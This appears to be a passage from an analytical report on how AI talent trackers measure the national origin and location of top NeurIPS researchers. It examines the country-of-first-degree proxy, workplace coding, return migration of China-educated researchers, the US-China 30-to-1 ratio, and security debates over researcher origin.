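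Secrecy at closed labs can't explain most of the decline in the US share since 2019. For that share to have stayed at 59%, American institutions would have needed about 24,400 researchers in 2025, and they had about 8,700 with papers at the conference. Closed labs would have to employ nearly 16,000 more people of the same standard who didn't publish there, almost twice the number of US-based authors that year.

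## What the country of a first degree can and cannot show

A researcher's origin can mean their country of birth, citizenship, schooling or first degree, and in arguments about security it can also mean where their loyalty lies. The tracker records only the country of the first degree. When the Carnegie Endowment reports that 57% of top researchers were of Chinese origin in 2025, it means 57% of the authors it traced had earned a bachelor's degree in China.

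The country of a first degree is a practical indicator of origin because researchers list their universities on LinkedIn and personal websites but rarely mention their citizenship. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a survey of where AI researchers expect to move, adds that students often take a first degree in the country where they were born. Sheehan and Zhuang call this indicator a "rough proxy".

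In *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, the 2019 study that preceded the tracker, MacroPolo assigned people to a country by their high school if it could find one, and by their first degree otherwise. It called those assigned to China "Chinese-born", but admitted that someone born in China with an American first degree would count as American if it could not find their high school. The tracker uses only the first degree.

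The tracker would count Fei-Fei Li as American and Kaiming He as Chinese, although both grew up in China and work in the United States. Li grew up in Sichuan and went to Princeton, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). The high-school rule would also count her as American, because she moved to New Jersey as a teenager and finished school there. Kaiming He took his first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong, and is now a professor at MIT.

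Sorting researchers by where they took their first degree is fine as long as the label is "country of first degree", but the reports often use other words. The first edition described the 53% of researchers working outside their degree country as "immigrants or foreign nationals". "Immigrants" can include people who have since become citizens. The second edition dropped "immigrants", called the corresponding 42% "foreign nationals" and described everyone else as staying in their "home countries". But many of the 42% may hold the citizenship of the country where they work, and an American who studied in Toronto and then went home would be counted as a foreign national in America.

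Journalists have made the same substitution. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that "American researchers" made up 28% of the most elite group in 2022, but that figure counts researchers with US first degrees. A New York Times article carried by WRAL TechWire, *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, was more careful and reported that about 18% of top researchers "come from U.S. undergraduate institutions". This 2022 share falls between those for 2019 (20%) and 2025 (13%).

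Some readers confuse where people studied with where they work. In July 2026, Chinese social media users were sharing the second edition's 47% figure as evidence that China had overtaken America in AI. *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, explained that the figure covers people who studied in China, many of whom had left.

### How often degree and nationality differ

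The survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues covers nearly the same population as the tracker, but it can't measure the mismatch because they had no citizenship data and used the country of the first degree instead. In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers, mostly authors from NeurIPS and another large conference, ICML, and 524 responded. They warned that using the first degree this way could misclassify up to 20% of people, but that figure comes from a different study's sample.

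An error of that size would distort survey findings about non-citizens. Among respondents in the United States with foreign first degrees, 40% said US immigration difficulties affected their thinking about moving. If a fifth of this group were US citizens with no such difficulties, the share among non-citizens would be 50%.

In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from American universities, asking separately about their countries of birth, citizenship and first degree.

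| Outside the United States by | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Country of birth | 44% (112 people) |
| Citizenship | 42% |
| First degree | 38% (97 people) |
| Current job | 17% (43 people) |

The totals are fairly close, but individual mismatches cancel out in them. At least 15 of the 112 people born abroad, or 13%, must have taken a first degree in America. The number is higher if any of the American-born respondents took theirs abroad. Eight percent of respondents were citizens of a country they weren't born in.

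For these young researchers, first degrees slightly understate the number of foreigners. For older researchers, they may well overstate it, because a professor who arrived from Tsinghua in 1995 has had time to become an American citizen. Most of the foreign-born people in the survey hadn't been in America long enough to do so. NeurIPS authors include both young and older researchers, so it isn't clear which error is larger.

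A 13% mismatch could change a ranking. In 2019, 31% of the tracker's researchers at US institutions had American first degrees and 27% had Chinese ones. If 13% of the Chinese-born researchers there had gone to American colleges, people born in China would have made up 31%, and the American share would have dropped to 27%. This is only an illustration, because Aiken and colleagues' 13% covers all nationalities. Their sample included only 21 people born in China, and they thought it underrepresented Chinese nationals.

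Official figures more often use citizenship. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States. In the tracker's first edition, 69% of researchers at US institutions had foreign first degrees. The figures don't conflict, because the report covers new graduates in many fields related to AI, while the tracker covers everyone with a sampled paper at one conference.

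### Headquarters, location and students

The tracker codes workplaces by headquarters or by location, and the two methods can put the same person in different countries. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* used headquarters, so it counted Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing as American and institutions based in Hong Kong as Chinese. Kaiming He was at that Beijing laboratory when he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. Nature has ranked the paper as this century's most cited research. He later left for America, so coding by location shows a move from China, while coding by headquarters places him at an American institution throughout.

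A researcher's location is the better code for questions about visas, because immigration law applies to people where they live. To find out which country's companies employ the talent, it is better to code by the employer's headquarters.

Coding researchers by their employer's headquarters rather than by where they work can shift national shares a good deal. Suppose 3% of a sample works in European laboratories owned by American companies, such as Google DeepMind in London. Coding by headquarters adds three percentage points to the American share and takes three from Europe's, so the gap between them widens by six.

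Coding employers by headquarters instead of location made little difference to China's figures in 2019. Counting Microsoft's Beijing staff as American should lower China's share of its own graduates, but that share was 34% by location and 37% by headquarters, a difference of about five people. The American share was 56% either way. Hong Kong may explain the higher figure, if its universities counted as Chinese under one code and separately under the other.

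A change of code or corrected records might also explain a discrepancy between the editions. The first edition reported that 53% of researchers worked outside their degree country, but the second reported a fall of 13 points to 42%, which implies an earlier figure of 55%.

MacroPolo also counted graduate students as working wherever they were studying. In its visa scenarios, it calculated that sending home all international students would remove more than 60% of the top-tier students in America and nearly 20% of all its top-tier researchers. Students must therefore have been somewhat under a third of the American total. Chinese students were 32% of the top-tier students in America, or about a tenth of all its top-tier researchers, while China-educated researchers, including students, were 29%. So roughly a third of the China-educated researchers counted as working in the United States were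 still studying, although the 88% stay rate among earlier graduates suggests that most would go on to jobs there.

### Whether people go back

MacroPolo's scenarios assumed that anyone who lost the right to stay in America would return to the country of their first degree. The best test of that assumption is Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of the 100 China-educated researchers. Only 13 had left US institutions by 2025, and ten of them went to China, so a Chinese first degree predicted where someone would go much better than whether they would leave.

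In MacroPolo's most drastic scenario, America loses all its China-educated researchers and its lead over China shrinks by two-thirds. That conclusion doesn't depend much on all of them going to China. On the published 2019 shares, the lead shrinks by about 70% if they all go there, and by about 63% if ten in 13 do. If none do, it still shrinks by 35%, because America loses them wherever they go.

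A bigger problem is that the scenario selects people by first degree. It removes everyone with a Chinese first degree, but revoking visas and immigration status wouldn't affect those who had become US citizens. Revoking them would affect Chinese citizens with American first degrees, whom the scenario leaves out.

In CSET's 2019 study of people with AI doctorates from American universities, fewer than 20% of those who left the United States went to China. This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it appears. The figure doesn't show where Chinese graduates would go, because it covers leavers of every nationality, including Europeans and Indians who had no particular reason to go to China.

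Sheehan and Zhuang found fewer returns to China than researchers' expectations suggested. In the survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 53% of respondents with Chinese first degrees put their chance of moving to China within three years above one in four. If they judged their chances correctly, at least 13% of all respondents with Chinese first degrees should have moved by 2022. Only 10% of Sheehan and Zhuang's group had moved to Chinese institutions after six years. The groups differ, but being open to a move clearly doesn't mean a researcher will make one.

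Many of the people who stayed had been at US universities in 2019 and then moved into industry, so the group was not made up only of long-settled professors. By 2025, 41 of the 87 worked for US companies, 40 were professors at US universities, and only six were still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The ten who went to Chinese institutions included two startup founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, so a headcount may understate what China gained.

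Sheehan and Zhuang coded each workplace by the location of its headquarters, so a researcher who "remained at a US institution" may not have "remained in the United States". KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 87 researchers "were still in the US", but one or two of them could be working for an American company in Beijing. In the same article, Sheehan calls America's success at keeping these researchers "honestly quite surprising".

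The follow-up can't show what would happen under MacroPolo's scenarios, in which people are forced to leave. A person's choice to stay is weak evidence of where they would go if they had to leave.

It also excludes anyone who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang think this group is growing, which is consistent with the Carnegie edition's figure that 69% of China-educated researchers were working in China in 2025. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. If that is right, following established NeurIPS authors is one of the slowest ways to detect the change.

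### The 30-to-1 ratio

The Carnegie edition puts the "balance of talent flows" between the United States and China at 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. That phrase is easy to misread. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) compared 30 Chinese researchers in America with one who "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) changed this to one researcher who "made the reverse move from the United States to China".

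The ratio compares how many researchers from each country are in the other, not how many moved in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2022 figure as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. Someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 1998 counts the same as someone who arrived last year.

Much of the imbalance comes from the number of graduates. China educated 57% of the 2025 sample and America 13%, so the ratio would be over 4 to 1 even if both countries' graduates were equally likely to move to the other. Dividing the 30 to 1 ratio by that figure gives about 7, which means a China-educated researcher was about seven times as likely to be working in America as an American-educated one was to be working in China.

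The "1" is also a weak measure of how well China recruits foreigners. A student from Shanghai who goes to college in California and returns to work in Shanghai counts as a US-origin researcher in China, while Europeans and Indians who move to China aren't included in it. In the whole Carnegie sample, the American-educated group in China probably has only 40 to 50 people, and returning Chinese citizens could easily be a large part of it.

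The fall from 46 to 30 may mean nothing. KrASIA reports that 38% of researchers at US organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If the second edition's sample was about as large as the first's, that is about 110 people, compared with two or three American-educated researchers in China. If there had been four American-educated researchers in China, the ratio would have been 28 to 1.

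IANS reported that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased, which is also ambiguous. The share of researchers in America who have Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in America almost certainly fell, since many more of them now work in China.

### Degree and loyalty

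Some American officials have reasons for treating Chinese origin as a security concern. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe many Chinese state and party programs that recruit talent at home and abroad for civilian and military goals. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House of Representatives' select committee on China, criticized Pentagon-funded research done with Chinese institutions. Donald Trump's May 2020 order bars graduate students and researchers who are Chinese nationals and have worked or studied at institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of putting civilian research to military use.

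So a place of study can matter in security screening. But the order targets particular institutions and applies only to Chinese nationals, while the tracker's published shares group together everyone with a Chinese first degree, whether or not their university does weapons research. The shares include people who are now American citizens and leave out Chinese citizens with a bachelor's degree from Michigan. They therefore can't show how many people the order's concerns apply to.

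A first degree doesn't show a person's allegiance or intent, and staying in America or going home doesn't prove loyalty or disloyalty either. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, half of those who had left America gave family reasons in their own words. Plans to settle are slightly better evidence of attachment, and 74% of the temporary residents working in America intended to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. That was only 50 people, though, from many countries.

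Suspicion based on origin also does harm. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Engineers also told them that US customs officers had searched their devices or those of people they knew. They cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. This is another definition of Chinese, and it can include people born and educated in America. MacroPolo had warned in 2019 that mistaken prosecutions and talk of students as spies were starting to affect whether Chinese researchers stayed, and that the effect might take time to appear in its data.

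In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) thinks it is more useful to ask how much America gains from Chinese students and would lose by shutting them out. Simon describes a "capture effect", in which American universities attract strong students and many of them stay in the country through their most productive years. The 87 who stayed are consistent with this effect. But a large average benefit doesn't rule out serious harm from a few people, so it doesn't fully answer the security argument.

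In 2019, CSET accepted that some worries about foreign talent were legitimate but warned that broad restrictions could backfire. It recommended studying how technology is transferred, working with allies, and considering disclosure laws for foreign recruitment programs. Those measures concern what people and institutions do, which a table of first degrees doesn't record.
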